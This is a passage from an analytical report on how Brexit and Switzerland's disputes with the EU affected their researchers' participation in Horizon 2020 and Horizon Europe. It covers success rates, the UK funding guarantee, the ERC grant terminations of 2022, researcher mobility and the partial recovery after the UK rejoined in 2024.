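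The British government tried to remove the financial part of this risk by guaranteeing to pay for British participants if the EU stopped doing so. The first guarantee, in August 2016, covered only the months up to that year's Autumn Statement, the government's budget update. Ministers extended it in October 2016 to the day of departure, and in July 2018 to the end of 2020. Interviewees called this gradual approach a policy mistake, because each extension reminded partners that the previous promise had an end date. Within four months of Switzerland's own vote, the Swiss government had promised to pay for Swiss partners. The British guarantee also did not settle whether British coordinators would be allowed to keep leading projects after the UK left.

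Universities also reacted to the uncertainty. Of the respondents, 46% said their organisation's support for applications had declined to some degree, and interviewees described the loss of specialist support offices. Some of the decline therefore came from within the UK.

### Success rates and selection

Of the grant winners surveyed, 48% thought their chances of success had fallen significantly after the referendum, and another 34% thought they had fallen slightly. But the Commission's data show that in every year of Horizon 2020, 13–17% of proposals with a British participant won a grant, compared with 10–13% of all proposals.

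The consultants also ran a regression to compare proposals while holding constant the year, the type of programme and the budget requested. The predicted success rate was 13.5% for proposals with a British participant and 11.1% for those without. Each additional British participant was associated with an increase of about 1.5 percentage points. DSIT concludes that British involvement increased a proposal's chances of success.

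Proposals with British participants won more often, but not necessarily because of those participants. Large consortia win more often than small ones, and a bid with sixteen partners is more likely to include a British one than a bid with three. The consultants tried to add the number of participants to their model, but the calculation failed to produce a result. A difference of one standard deviation in consortium size goes with a difference of about two percentage points in the success rate, nearly as much as the whole British advantage. The consultants argue that size cannot matter much because its correlation with success is only 0.06, but that is not negligible for an outcome as rare as winning a grant. The requested budget captures some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Counting participations instead of proposals removes the advantage, and the success rate is then 15% both for the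 UK and for all countries.

Selection is a more serious problem for judging whether the fears were justified. Suppose that before the vote 100 bids included a British partner. In 60, the partner was outstanding and the bid had an 18% chance of success. In the other 40, the partner was ordinary and the chance was 6%. The average success rate was 13.2%. After the vote, coordinators stop inviting the ordinary partners, and experts start marking down every British bid, which cuts its chance by a fifth. The 60 remaining bids now succeed 14.4% of the time, so the British success rate has risen even though experts are treating British bids worse.

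Some evidence suggests that coordinators did select in this way. For the appendices, the consultants interviewed partners in EOSC-Life, a project that linked 13 European research infrastructures in the life sciences. The interviewees thought that British members had been safe because each partner brought data and skills that the others could not replace. They said that in projects where teams were more interchangeable, partners who saw the UK as a risk would have left it out.

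The UK's share of bids halved, so the loss of weaker bids could have raised the British success rate considerably, yet the rate stayed within the same narrow band above the average throughout. A hidden penalty would have had to offset this selection effect almost exactly every year, which would be quite a coincidence. The simpler reading is that experts went on treating British bids as before, and that coordinators gave up good partners to avoid a penalty that did not exist.

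The leadership figures are the main reason for doubt. British organisations led or hosted about 37% of their bids throughout the programme, so British-led bids fell in line with all British bids, by about a third between 2014 and 2020. But the number of British-led projects fell by nearly half from 2016 to 2020. The gap may come from how the consultants counted, because the two falls start in different years and leaders include people who host their own ERC or MSCA grant. It could also mean British-led bids were winning less often by the end. The regression could not detect this because it included only whether a British organisation took part.

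### British and Swiss universities against their peers

In *Institutional barriers to participation in EU framework programs*, Cavallaro and Lepori (2020) compared British and Swiss universities over time with similar universities elsewhere in Europe. For the UK, they chose the universities closest in size, reputation and experience of EU projects (Cavallaro 2021, *Brexit and Horizon Europe*). After the Brexit vote, British universities joined and led fewer collaborative projects, while the matched universities gained.

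The researchers' main finding is that uncertainty in the UK did more damage than actual restrictions in Switzerland. Cavallaro gives two reasons. The Swiss government promised to fund every Swiss participant, and the Swiss dispute never put the country's whole relationship with the EU in doubt, as Brexit did. He also assumes that partners join a consortium partly for the chance of later work, such as a follow-up project with the same team. This helps explain why a known restriction can do less harm than an unknown one. A coordinator who knows that a Swiss laboratory will bring its own money and cannot lead can give it a suitable role. Coordinators could not plan in the same way for a British laboratory whose status in two years' time was uncertain.

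The comparison somewhat overstates the British effect because the matched universities gained from British losses, so some of the lost places count twice. This bias is greater for a large country than for a small one. Spread evenly, the UK's lost share would have raised everyone else's participation by about 7%, whereas the share Switzerland lost in the first eighteen months of Horizon 2020 would have raised it by only about 1.5%. The bias is still small compared with the British decline. The Swiss restrictions were also only partial, so the finding does not show that uncertainty is worse than full exclusion, which neither country had yet experienced.

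The UK's decline was also slower than Switzerland's. Switzerland's share of participations in grants was 44% below its FP7 level within eighteen months and then began to recover. The UK's share of the money requested in bids fell by about a seventh in the first year and took four years to halve. Although these are different measures, the size of the contrast suggests that the greater damage in the British case came from how long the decline lasted. Swiss researchers knew by December 2014 what they could apply for and when full access might return, while British researchers waited four and a half years to find out.

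### Central universities, mobility grants and small firms

In both countries, the universities most central to the EU's research networks, those with many partners and a position linking other groups, lost more than less central ones. Cavallaro and Lepori connect this to how consortia form. Central universities get many of their places through repeated invitations and leading roles, which depend on partners' confidence that they will still be taking part in a few years. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because universities with more projects have more to lose.

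This result fits poorly with the idea that coordinators kept only the strongest British partners, because the most central universities should then have lost least. Both can be true if coordinators kept British teams whose skills were hard to replace, wherever they worked, but stopped asking the large universities to lead. In *From Horizon 2020 to Horizon Europe*, Cavallaro (2021) nevertheless expected the less connected universities to suffer most after 2020, because losing EU students' fees and regional funds would hurt them more.

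Among grants to individuals, MSCA grants fell more than ERC grants. Cavallaro found no negative link between the Brexit vote and the number of ERC grants at British universities. Many ERC applicants already worked at the university that would host them, whereas MSCA fellows normally have to move to another country and MSCA doctoral networks need partners abroad. A young researcher choosing between Manchester and Utrecht in 2018 had to think about visas, a partner's right to work and whether the job could lead to a longer stay. Cavallaro attributes the steady ERC results to the prestige of the top British universities and warns that Brexit might affect them later. About half of the UK's ERC grant holders were foreign nationals, who could leave more easily than British ones.

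The UK's total funding understates how far its collaboration with partners abroad declined, because ERC grants held up. ERC and MSCA grants together made up 45% of the EU money that British organisations won in Horizon 2020.

Cavallaro and Lepori found that participation by small and medium-sized UK firms also fell steeply. This agrees with the ministry's count of bids from these firms, which fell 39%, almost twice the fall among larger companies. Cavallaro and Lepori conclude that clear rules on trade and the movement of people matter for participation, as well as the rules of the research programme itself. This is plausible for small firms, which may join projects mainly to find customers abroad and which have fewer staff than universities or large companies to follow rule changes.

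### A simulated departure

While British participation was declining, Jesús Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated how its complete loss would affect research collaboration in the rest of Europe. Their study appeared in the journal *Chaos* in June 2020, and the American Institute of Physics summarised it in *Brexit's and research networks* (2020). The researchers built a network of 19,200 organisations from Horizon 2020 projects, deleted the British ones, and measured how well the remaining organisations were still connected. They did this separately for the programme's three main parts: Excellent Science, which includes the ERC and the MSCA; Industrial Leadership; and Societal Challenges.

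Networks in which a few members have very many links usually survive random losses well, but they suffer badly when they lose their best-connected members. The team therefore compared the loss of the British organisations with the loss of organisations chosen at random. Their main measure was global efficiency. In its standard form it is

global efficiency = average, over all pairs of organisations, of 1 ÷ (number of steps between them).

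If a Polish institute and a Portuguese one have both worked with Cambridge but never with each other, they are two steps apart, and their pair contributes 1/2 to the average. If Cambridge leaves the network, their shortest remaining route may run through Leuven and Vienna, which is three steps and contributes 1/3. Local efficiency applies the same calculation only to each organisation's direct partners, so it measures whether a group of collaborators can still reach each other when one of them leaves.

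Removing the British organisations lowered global efficiency more than local efficiency. Long-distance connections across Europe weakened, but small groups of regular collaborators mostly held together. The damage was greatest in Excellent Science, where British institutions were most central. This was also the only part of the programme where the largest clusters of collaborators regrouped.

The simulation's predictions have come true only in part. British organisations never disappeared from Horizon 2020, and they still held 6% of the places in bids in 2020. The model also removed them without replacing them, whereas in reality matched universities elsewhere gained the projects that British ones lost. It therefore gives roughly an upper limit on the harm to other countries' networks. The harm it predicted for Excellent Science fits the decline in MSCA grants but not the steady number of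 ERC grants. Hladchenko found no substantial change in co-authorship between nine older EU member states and the UK after Brexit. This is closer to the prediction that established groups would hold together than to the prediction that wider connections would weaken.

### Who left and who came back

Researchers can also carry collaborations across borders by moving. Sanlitürk, Aref and colleagues (2024), in *Homecoming After Brexit*, used the addresses on scientific papers to track researchers' moves into and out of the UK. From Scopus, a large commercial index of publications, they extracted 12.4 million papers from 1996 to 2019 by about 1.6 million people who had published at least once from a UK institution. They recorded a move when the country in a researcher's address changed. They used one algorithm to fill in missing countries and another to separate people who shared a name, since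 two such people could look like one person who had moved abroad.

The team limited its main analysis to active researchers who had moved between countries and whom it could trace in every year from 2013 to 2019. It grouped them by academic origin (the country of their first publication) and estimated how their probability of moving changed after the Brexit vote.

| Group | Move | Change in probability after the vote |
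|---|---|---|
| First published in an EU country | Leaving the UK | about +86% |
| First published in the UK | Leaving the UK | about −14% |
| First published in the UK | Moving (back) to the UK | about +65% |

The percentages are relative. If 5 in 100 researchers of EU origin had left each year before the vote, an 86% increase would mean that about 9 in 100 left each year afterwards. Sanlitürk and colleagues found that more scholars with an EU background left, while more with a British background returned and fewer went away. They found no brain drain, in the sense of a net loss of scholars.

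The strongest reason to connect the change with the vote is that the two groups moved in opposite directions. A general rise in mobility, or a shortage of jobs in British universities, should have pushed both the same way. The sample contains only people who move between countries, and most researchers do not, so the figures do not describe all academics. Academic origin also differs from nationality. A German who wrote a first paper during a doctorate at Oxford counts as British, and a Briton who started in Leiden counts as European. Such cases probably blur the contrast between the groups, so the difference between nationalities may be larger. Papers also appear some time after the work is done, so some moves recorded in 2017 must have taken place before the vote, and some made in 2019 are missing.

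British staff records, which do include nationality, show a similar pattern. The number of academics from other EU countries who left the UK for a university job abroad rose 47% in 2017, from 340 to 500, according to Makowski's *Increase in Academics Leaving the UK Since Brexit Vote*. In 2019, EU academics made up about 17% of academic staff but more than a fifth of the 32,000 people who left British higher education for any reason, according to Times Higher Education's *More European staff leaving UK for universities abroad post-Brexit*. The second comparison is weaker evidence of a Brexit effect, since foreign staff may leave more often than British staff regardless of Brexit.

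The departures may not have reduced collaboration at first. A biologist who goes home from Edinburgh to Munich usually takes along unfinished papers and contacts with former colleagues, and for a few years may publish more with the UK than a biologist who never left Munich. Collaboration is more likely to fall later, if fewer young Europeans come to the UK and form such ties. Giulio Marini, who studies university staff at University College London, told Times Higher Education that EU academics aged 40 or over were staying in British universities, while the number of younger ones was falling.

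## United Kingdom 2021–2026: three years outside Horizon Europe and the return

British organisations' share of places in Horizon 2020 bids halved while they still had full rights. In 2021 they lost some of those rights, and for three years they could not lead Pillar II projects and received almost no EU money from new calls, although the British government funded them instead. Comparing this period with the years before and after gives a rough idea of how much harm exclusion did beyond what uncertainty had already caused.

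### An agreement that waited three years

The UK and the EU agreed on British access to Horizon Europe in December 2020, as part of their post-Brexit Trade and Cooperation Agreement. Access could start only once a joint committee had adopted the detailed terms, and the EU delayed that step. According to Research Professional News' *UK government launches 'formal consultations' with European Commission to secure association*, the delay came amid a dispute over the Northern Ireland Protocol. The protocol, part of the UK's withdrawal agreement, kept Northern Ireland under EU rules for trade in goods to avoid a hard border with the Republic of Ireland. The British government refused to apply the protocol in full and threatened to override it.

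In August 2022 the British government began formal consultations, the first step in the treaty's dispute procedure. It had set aside around £15 billion for Horizon Europe, according to its announcement (*UK launches formal consultations with EU over access to scientific programmes*). If the dispute had gone to a tribunal, the tribunal would have had up to 160 days to report. Universities on both sides wanted a settlement. Kurt Deketelaere, who headed the League of European Research Universities, had no sympathy for the British position on the protocol, but he told Times Higher Education that the Commission had been "completely wrong" in its handling of British association (*UK launches legal dispute against EU over Horizon exclusion*).

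The Windsor Framework, a new deal on Northern Ireland's trade rules, settled the underlying dispute in early 2023. The Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities, wrote in its briefing *Horizon Europe* (2023) that the deal "removed the biggest roadblock". The two sides took another six months to agree on terms. They announced the result on 7 September 2023 and signed it on 4 December, and British organisations regained full rights from the 2024 calls onwards. Agence Europe's *A political agreement has been reached on UK's participation in Horizon Europe* put the expected British payment at about €2.43 billion a year.

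The dispute that kept British researchers out of Horizon Europe was about customs and borders, so they and their partners could do little to end it or predict when it would end.

### What British teams could still do

Because the UK was still formally in the process of joining, its researchers could bid in nearly all calls, and experts assessed their bids as usual. The UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024*, published in June 2026, lists only two general restrictions. British organisations could not coordinate Pillar II projects or hold the ERC's Proof of Concept grants, which help ERC grant holders develop their results for practical use. The EU also closed 18 of the 1,163 topics in the 2023 and 2024 calls to the UK. Closed calls can therefore explain very little of any fall in British participation, even less than they did in Switzerland after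 2014.

The remaining problem was money. In November 2021, the British government launched a funding guarantee to address it, run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency.

### How the guarantee worked

Suppose the Dutch group with the drought-warning system had invited a laboratory in Leeds to join a bid in 2022, with a budget of €500,000. For the laboratory to qualify for the UK's guarantee funding, the bid had to list it as a beneficiary, a partner that asks for EU money, even though the EU would probably not pay it. According to UKRI's *Apply for Horizon Europe guarantee funding*, the scheme covered UK-based organisations that had won a place in a project under the 2021, 2022 or 2023 work programmes and had their own budget as a beneficiary in the original proposal.

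If the bid won, the Commission, usually through the coordinator, offered the laboratory the choice of staying in the project as an associated partner, without EU money, or withdrawing. The University of Cambridge's research office advised its staff to stay in most cases. The laboratory could apply to UKRI only after the coordinator and the Commission had signed the grant agreement. UKRI checked the documents but did not assess the science again. If a project had several British partners, each applied separately.

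UKRI normally took about 30 days to make an offer, or up to 90 if documents were missing. Cambridge warned its researchers that any spending before the offer arrived was at their own risk. UKRI then paid in pounds, at regular intervals, for the life of the project. For agreements signed by the end of 2022, it converted euros at a rate of at most €1.16 to the pound, so the laboratory's €500,000 became about £431,000. At the 2023 rate, it would have been about £423,000.

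The scheme also protected the other partners. If the consortium spent the EU money meant for Leeds on additional work, UKRI still paid for everything the laboratory had promised to do. A consortium with a British partner could therefore end up with a larger total budget than one without, as some Swiss teams had found in their own case a few years earlier.

The process was shorter for winners of individual grants. Once the Commission withdrew its offer or the winner ended preparations for signing, UKRI issued a replacement grant of the same value at the British host. UKRI's latest count of the cost covers the period up to 1 April 2026.

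| Type of guarantee grant | Offers issued | Value (£ million) | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative and other grants | 2,768 | 1,139.5 | £412,000 |
| ERC | 537 | 819.8 | £1.53 million |
| MSCA | 1,081 | 243.6 | £225,000 |
| Total | 4,386 | 2,202.9 | £502,000 |

UKRI made offers on 99% of the applications that passed its initial checks, so the government kept its promise almost completely. ERC winners received 12% of the offers but 37% of the money.

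### What money could not replace

A British organisation that had coordinated a successful Pillar II bid had to hand the coordinator role to a partner in an EU member state. Its scientists could continue to direct the research, but the partner took over formal leadership, the management budget and direct contact with the Commission. In MSCA doctoral networks, where several institutions jointly train doctoral students, British partners could not lead the management work package.

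The UK's replacement for an ERC grant was worth the same as the original, but holders could move it only between UK institutions. Holders of an ERC grant can take it across much of Europe, which gives them a strong position in negotiations with universities. British winners could describe their project as "selected by the ERC, funded by UKRI". Fellows on MSCA replacement grants could not join the MSCA alumni association, though its British branch admitted them as "Chapter Friends". McMurray, an ERC winner based in the UK, told Research Professional News that the choice was to move to the EU or accept a "second-rate version of the grant" (*Horizon Europe winners “disappointed” as time runs out to move their grant*).

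The guarantee also came with short deadlines. It first covered only grants that the partners expected to sign by the end of December 2022. On 19 December the government extended it to calls closing by 31 March 2023, and on 6 March, according to the UK government (2023), to calls closing by the end of June. It covered all the 2023 calls only after the September agreement. A coordinator choosing partners in January 2023 for a September deadline could not know whether a British partner would have any funding. The government had made the same mistake with its Horizon 2020 guarantee, which it also extended in stages.

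Joanna Burton, a spokeswoman for the Russell Group, said that the short December extension reassured researchers and kept the possibility of association open. A promise for the whole of Horizon Europe would have reassured partners more, but the Commission might have taken it as a sign that the UK had given up on joining.

Small gaps remained after the return. In 2024 and later, a few calls of the Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the health industry, drew on EU budgets from before 2024. British organisations could not receive EU money from these calls or use the guarantee, which covered only calls from 2021 to 2023 and required applicants to have asked for EU money.

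### The ERC terminations of 2022

On 8 April 2022 the ERC wrote to about 150 UK-based researchers who had won grants in its 2021 calls, telling them they could keep the grant if they moved to an institution in an eligible country within two months. Times Higher Education's *UK ERC grantees inundated with offers as two-month deadline nears* (2022) describes how universities on the continent tried to recruit them. In June the ERC extended the deadline from the 8th to the 29th to give those still making arrangements more time.

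Immediately after the deadline, the ERC told Research Professional News that it was terminating 115 grants and transferring 19 to institutions abroad, and that 12 cases were still open (*Nineteen researchers are leaving UK to keep their European Research Council funding*). Most accounts round the total of 146 to 150.

The final count, from December 2022, is larger, with 23 of 174 UK-based winners moving, about one in eight, compared with four of 66 in Switzerland (Science|Business, *Winners of 27 European Research Council grants leave the UK and Switzerland*, 2022). The total probably grew because the ERC gave the freed grants to researchers on its reserve list, some of whom were also based in the UK. Those researchers then had two months to make the same decision, and the ERC repeated this until it had spent the budget.

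Research therefore usually continued after a grant was terminated. The 151 winners who stayed were in principle eligible for the same sum from UKRI, and the ERC's money went to other applicants, most of them probably in other countries. Still, seven in eight turned down one of Europe's most prestigious awards to stay, which suggests that researchers find it very hard to change countries. McMurray had recently moved internationally with family and could not do so again.

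The figure of 23 almost certainly understates how many people left, because it covers only the 2021 calls. ERA Portal Austria's *ERC publishes final list of researchers receiving funding* (2024) notes that many UK-based winners in the 2022 calls also had to decline their grants, and Cambridge reported that winners of the 2023 Advanced Grants, the ERC's awards for established researchers, had received similar letters. If the ratio of leavers to stayers was the same in all three years, the 537 ERC guarantee grants imply about 80 departures. The count also leaves out doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who may have gone with the winners.

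It also misses researchers who expected trouble and chose a host in, for example, Amsterdam before applying, since the ERC would record them as Dutch winners. The government's statistics are consistent with such moves but cannot confirm them. British hosts accounted for 19.4% of ERC proposals in 2014 and 10.9% in 2021. These figures also qualify Cavallaro's earlier finding of no negative link between the Brexit vote and ERC grants at British universities. His study covered only the first years after the vote, whereas the UK's share of ERC money fell from 21.9% in 2015 to roughly 14% by the end of Horizon 2020.

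### The lowest point and the recovery

The June 2026 statistics group projects by the year of their call. The table shows the UK's share of the whole programme on several measures. The university and firm figures are shares of the money that went to organisations of the same type in all countries.

| UK share of | Highest since 2014 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 relative to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
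| All funding | 16.0% (2015) | 5.8% | 9.3% | 58% |
| Places in funded projects | 13.0% (2014) | 5.2% | 7.5% | 58% |
| Places in bids | 13.2% (2016) | 5.4% | 7.2% | 55% |
| Pillar I funding | 21.2% (2014) | 11.0% | 14.3% | 67% |
| ERC funding | 21.9% (2015) | 12.1% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Pillar II funding | 13.4% (2015) | 3.7% | 6.2% | 46% |
| Pillar II coordinators | 12.4% (2015) | none | 5.6% | 45% |
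| Pillar III funding | 16.2% (2015) | 5.4% | 5.1% | 31% |
| Funding for universities | 26.6% (2014) | 11.3% | 15.9% | 60% |
| Funding for firms | 10.7% (2014) | 3.9% | 4.5% | 42% |

*Realising our potential* (2026), a report from Universities UK International, the international arm of the British universities' association, covers the same years with partly different data. The UK's share continued to fall in 2021, rose slightly in 2022 and reached its lowest point in 2023. The report attributes the 2022 rise to a large number of ERC awards and to British success in big calls on clean aviation. In 2024 the share rose again, the first clear improvement since 2016, and British organisations received €994 million in EU grants.

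Most of the decline in the British share of places in bids happened before the exclusion. The share was about 6% in 2020, according to the Technopolis evaluation, and 5.4% at its lowest in 2023. The two sources do not cover exactly the same calls, but the further loss is clearly small compared with the halving before 2021. One likely reason is that partners who would drop a British team over political risk had already done so by 2020. Clearer rules may also have helped, because coordinators knew from late 2021 that a British partner could not lead and would probably bring its own money.

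Exclusion may still have delayed a recovery in UK participation. Participation rose as soon as association began in 2024, and it might have risen in 2021 if association had begun then. A comparison with 2020 cannot show this delay.

### Why the sources give different shares

The 60% rise in the UK's funding share between 2023 and 2024 probably overstates the improvement. For 2021 to 2023 the UK government counted the money British applicants requested in successful bids, and for 2024 it counted the EU's contribution to signed grants. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, because some successful bids never lead to a grant and others change in value. The UK's share of places in bids, which is counted the same way every year, rose by a third, from 5.4% to 7.2%. That is the safer estimate of the increase in British participation, although it doesn't measure the size of the grants.

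The difference in method probably also explains the largest disagreement between sources. Universities UK International puts the UK's share of Pillar I funding in 2023 at 8%, whereas the government puts it at 11%. Both put the 2024 share at about 14%. For the years of exclusion, the universities' report uses UKRI's records, which presumably cover guarantee grants and so would omit winners who took their grants abroad. The government counts every bid that the experts judged successful. Its figure is therefore a better measure of how well British applicants competed, and it implies a rise of three points in 2024 rather than six.

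Pillar III, which supports innovation and young companies, rose slightly in 2024 according to the universities and fell slightly according to the government. The result depends on whether an analyst excludes the EIC Fund, in which the UK takes no part, from the total.

Sources also disagree on the UK's share of MSCA money in 2024. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts it at 17.1%, or €175.5 million, in *UK-based researchers are once again the top beneficiaries* (2026), while the government puts it at 14.9%. This disagreement is harder to resolve because EEAS does not explain its calculation, and the two may have included different calls. Either figure makes the UK a leading recipient.

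Evroux reports that by 9 January 2026 the UK had more participations in Horizon Europe than any other associated country, but Norway had received more EU money. The UK's cumulative total of €1.32 billion excludes the £2.2 billion that UKRI has offered for projects from the first three years, so it is a poor measure of how British teams performed over the whole programme.

### Individual grants first

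British researchers were competitive in Pillar I from the first year of association. They won 56 ERC Advanced Grants in 2024, 60% more than any other country, according to the Russell Group. In the 2025 calls, the UK came first in ERC Consolidator Grants, with 65 of 349, and second in Starting Grants. Science|Business' *Following a post-Brexit hiatus, UK researchers now lead MSCA and ERC funding* reports that the UK ranked first in MSCA funding and second in ERC grants for the year. British institutions will host 347 of the latest MSCA postdoctoral fellows, and Spain is second with 182.

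These grants could return quickly because an applicant needs only a good idea and a host, not partners in other countries who trust the UK's status for the next four years. Researchers at British universities had also kept applying for ERC and MSCA grants throughout the exclusion, with UKRI paying the winners, so the universities still had experience with the applications. Nadine Dijkstra, a neuroscientist, came from the Netherlands to University College London on an MSCA fellowship, won an ERC Starting Grant in 2024 and opened her own laboratory there in early 2025.

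Success with individual grants is therefore weak evidence that networks of collaborators have recovered, although it helps them indirectly, because a postdoctoral fellow normally moves from another country and keeps contacts there. Within the MSCA, the UK did less well in the 2025 call for doctoral networks, which require several institutions to apply together. It tied for fourth place there but came second in staff exchanges, which also depend on partners, so the MSCA results do not show a clear difference between individual and collaborative grants.

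### Partners, coordinators and firms in Pillar II

The UK's share of Pillar II funding rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, less than half of its peak. The share of Pillar II proposals with at least one British applicant was 43.1% in 2024, nearly four fifths of its 2016 peak of 54.5%. This share can be high while the funding share is low because a consortium of sixteen counts even if only one member is British. Universities UK International found that British organisations joined a wider range of projects in 2024, but relatively few of these projects had several British partners. Coordinators who once invited several British organisations may now invite only one.

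British organisations regained leading roles about as fast as ordinary places in consortia, which is surprising given that they had led no Pillar II projects for three years. They made up 5.6% of coordinators in 2024, up from 2.7% in 2020 but still less than half their 2015 share. In 2020 consortia had good reason to avoid a British coordinator, because the UK was about to leave the programme. By 2024 that reason was gone, and British groups that wanted to lead could start their own bids without waiting for an invitation.

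The recovery also differed between subjects. In digital technology, industry and space, the British share of funding fell from 5.1% in 2021 to 1.7% in 2023, then rose to 4.6% in 2024. In climate, energy and mobility, it rose even during the exclusion, from 5.7% in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024. In culture and social research, it fell every year from 2021 to 2024, including the year the UK returned. Some subjects have only a few dozen large projects, so one or two successful bids can change the figures, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

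Firms recovered more slowly than universities. In 2024 the universities' share of funding rose by 4.6 percentage points and the firms' share by 0.6. Small and medium-sized firms received 5.2%, up from 4.0% in 2020 but well below the 13.5% of 2015. Larger firms received a higher share during the exclusion (4.9% in 2022) than after it (3.2% in 2024), though the clean aviation calls may explain the 2022 figure. Universities have permanent staff who follow EU programmes, and they bid whenever a call suits a department, while a company that stopped bidding in 2018 has to decide again that bidding is worth the effort.

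### Why consortia are slower to return

A lack of preparation time explains part of the gap in 2024. The UK and the EU announced their agreement in September 2023, and some of the 2024 calls closed early that year. In Science|Business' *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group* (2025), Russell Group universities say this left researchers little or no time to build a consortium. British teams could not prepare bids at a normal pace until 2025.

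Having time to prepare a bid helps little if potential partners no longer consider UK institutions. One university told Universities UK International that established partners in Europe had not wanted to include it as a beneficiary, which "damaged relationships and our reputation as a reliable partner". Another wrote that the guarantee was "clearly" insufficient to convince its staff or its EU partners. The universities named uncertainty as the main reason for their lower participation between 2021 and 2023, even though funding was available. They want the government to pay for association, so they have an interest in stressing the limits of national funding. But the low Pillar II figures under a guarantee that paid almost everyone are consistent with their account.

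Consortia also grow out of earlier consortia. Imperial College London led DIAMONDS, a Horizon 2020 project with 29 research partners that developed a rapid blood test to diagnose the cause of an illness. It grew out of a series of collaborations that began under FP6, the programme before FP7. The series received €60 million from the EU over almost 20 years. A British team that stayed out of the 2021 calls is missing from the projects that will produce the bids of 2025 and 2026. The same effect helped teams that stayed in. Newcastle University joined a project in 2022 to make hydrogen from dirty water, and in 2024 a follow-up project won €4 million in Pillar II.

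Universities had also lost some of the staff who help researchers write EU bids. The evidence is mainly testimony from the interviews and survey in the Technopolis evaluation, rather than a count of closures. It covers the whole period since the referendum, so it is unclear how much of the loss dates from the exclusion itself. But uncertainty about access is a plausible cause, because a university that does not know whether its researchers will be eligible in two years has little reason to renew the contract of someone who specialises in EU budgets. Universities UK International makes the same connection, saying that research offices need a clear long-term strategy to decide on their resources.

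Experience among researchers probably declined for the same reason. The number of British organisations taking part in at least one bid had already fallen by a third between 2014 and 2020. A lecturer appointed in 2017 could have reached 2024 without ever joining a European consortium, and older colleagues who used to lead consortia may have retired. Universities had to teach researchers about European bids again, which supports this account. In the Russell Group's *The benefits of associating to EU research and innovation programmes* (2024), member universities describe training potential applicants and helping them to find partners.

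Norway's experience suggests that permanent support can help a country win more EU research funding. Its research council hosts 45 advisers on EU programmes, consults more than 200 experts on future calls, and helps to pay for writing proposals. When FP7 finished, Norway's share of this funding stood at 1.68%. Over Horizon 2020 it grew to 2.22%, and it is now about 3%. Other changes in Norway over these years may explain part of the increase. Universities UK International doubts that the British support system has the resources to match the UK's ambitions.

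In 2024 the British government funded small grants to help rebuild collaboration between British and French researchers who planned to bid together. Coventry University and the French atomic energy commission, CEA, used one to prepare a project on pollution from hydrogen equipment, which won €2 million in 2025. This one success doesn't prove that the scheme works, but it is consistent with the idea that many teams lack contacts more than money.

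The Russell Group's members report that doubts over British participation after 2027 make European partners cautious about investing in complex partnerships. Even within the current programme, the Commission decides late whether British organisations may enter calls it restricts for security reasons. British officials said at a meeting in December 2025 that these late decisions could undermine confidence in joint work on critical technologies (European Commission, *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes*, 2025).

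### How complete the return is

When the UK rejoined, Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association expected joint projects to "snap back", according to EA WorldView. He thought people would only need to call the British colleagues they had been afraid to call before. Supporters of this view can point to the first year, when every overall measure of participation improved despite the short notice. In *Rupture to renewal*, an essay for the research charity Wellcome, Smith describes a strongly upward trend and growing involvement in collaborative projects. The Commission noted an encouraging increase in British applications during 2025.

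The government describes the UK's figures for 2024 as a partial recovery to those of about 2018 or 2019, when the British share had already fallen a long way. In December 2025 the Commission still put overall British participation at the level of the last years of Horizon 2020, below the average for that programme. Short notice can explain a weak 2024, but it is a less convincing explanation two years after association began.

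The Russell Group's estimate that the UK wins 60–70% of the collaborative grants it used to win is consistent with the 46% in the table, which compares 2024 with the 2015 peak. The UK's 6.2% share in 2024 would be 60–70% of an earlier share of about 9–10%, a plausible average for Horizon 2020 as a whole, during which the British share of this funding fell from 13.4% to less than 6.2%. The 2015 peak is also a demanding standard because more countries have since joined the programme, and each country's share tends to shrink as the group grows.

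British success rates are another reason for caution about the speed of the recovery. The share of proposals with a British applicant that succeeded fell from 19.6% in 2022, the highest since 2014, to 14.0% in 2024. The remaining bids during the exclusion probably came from strong teams with loyal partners, and many less experienced applicants joined them after the return. If so, the fall is a normal result of wider participation, but it also means that British grants will grow more slowly than bids.

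The UK's incomplete recovery in Horizon Europe has left a funding gap large enough to matter politically. The UK expected to pay about €2.43 billion a year, and the 2024 calls brought back €994 million, though that total excludes several parts of the programme. The European Parliament has expressed concern about the automatic rebate the UK could receive because of such a gap. A rebate would reduce the British government's loss but would not restore researchers' missing partnerships.

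The Pillar II results for 2025 will be a better test than those for 2024, because British teams had a full year to prepare for the 2025 calls. The last of these calls close in 2026, and the data will be complete about a year later.

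## Switzerland 2021–2026: exclusion with national replacement funding

While the UK waited to join Horizon Europe, its researchers could still apply for almost every grant, and the British government paid the winners. Switzerland also funded its researchers, but from 2021 most of them could not apply for ERC grants, and they had no date for rejoining the programme. Switzerland's four years outside it are therefore fairly close to a test of whether money alone can sustain a collaboration network.

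### What closed in 2021

In late May 2021 the Federal Council broke off talks with the EU on an institutional agreement, which would have set common rules for the treaties that give Switzerland access to the EU market. As in 2014, the dispute was not about science, but according to SERI's *The Impact of Switzerland's Participation in the EU Framework Programmes* (2026), the EU then linked market access to research cooperation and classified Switzerland as a non-associated country.

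About a third of Horizon Europe's calls closed to Swiss organisations, including nearly all ERC grants, the MSCA's postdoctoral fellowships and the EIC Accelerator, which supports young companies. A Swiss member of a group of leading researchers could still receive ERC money through a Synergy Grant, according to EuroTech Universities, an alliance to which EPFL belongs. Switzerland also lost access to research in fields the EU considers strategic, such as quantum technology. Its membership of Fusion for Energy, the body that manages Europe's share of the ITER reactor, lapsed from 2021 to 2025, according to E2's *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026).

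In the other two thirds of the calls, Swiss teams could join a consortium but not coordinate it. They could still lead a work package, one of the blocks of tasks that make up a project. SERI writes that the ban on coordinators from non-associated countries was new in Horizon Europe, so a formal ban is less likely to explain the shortage of Swiss coordinators in 2014–2016.

### The replacement schemes

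The Swiss parliament had approved money in 2020 for Horizon Europe and related programmes. Fill and Bamert explain in *Swiss participation in Horizon Europe* that SERI could spend this money on Swiss researchers instead, because Switzerland now owed the EU no annual contribution.

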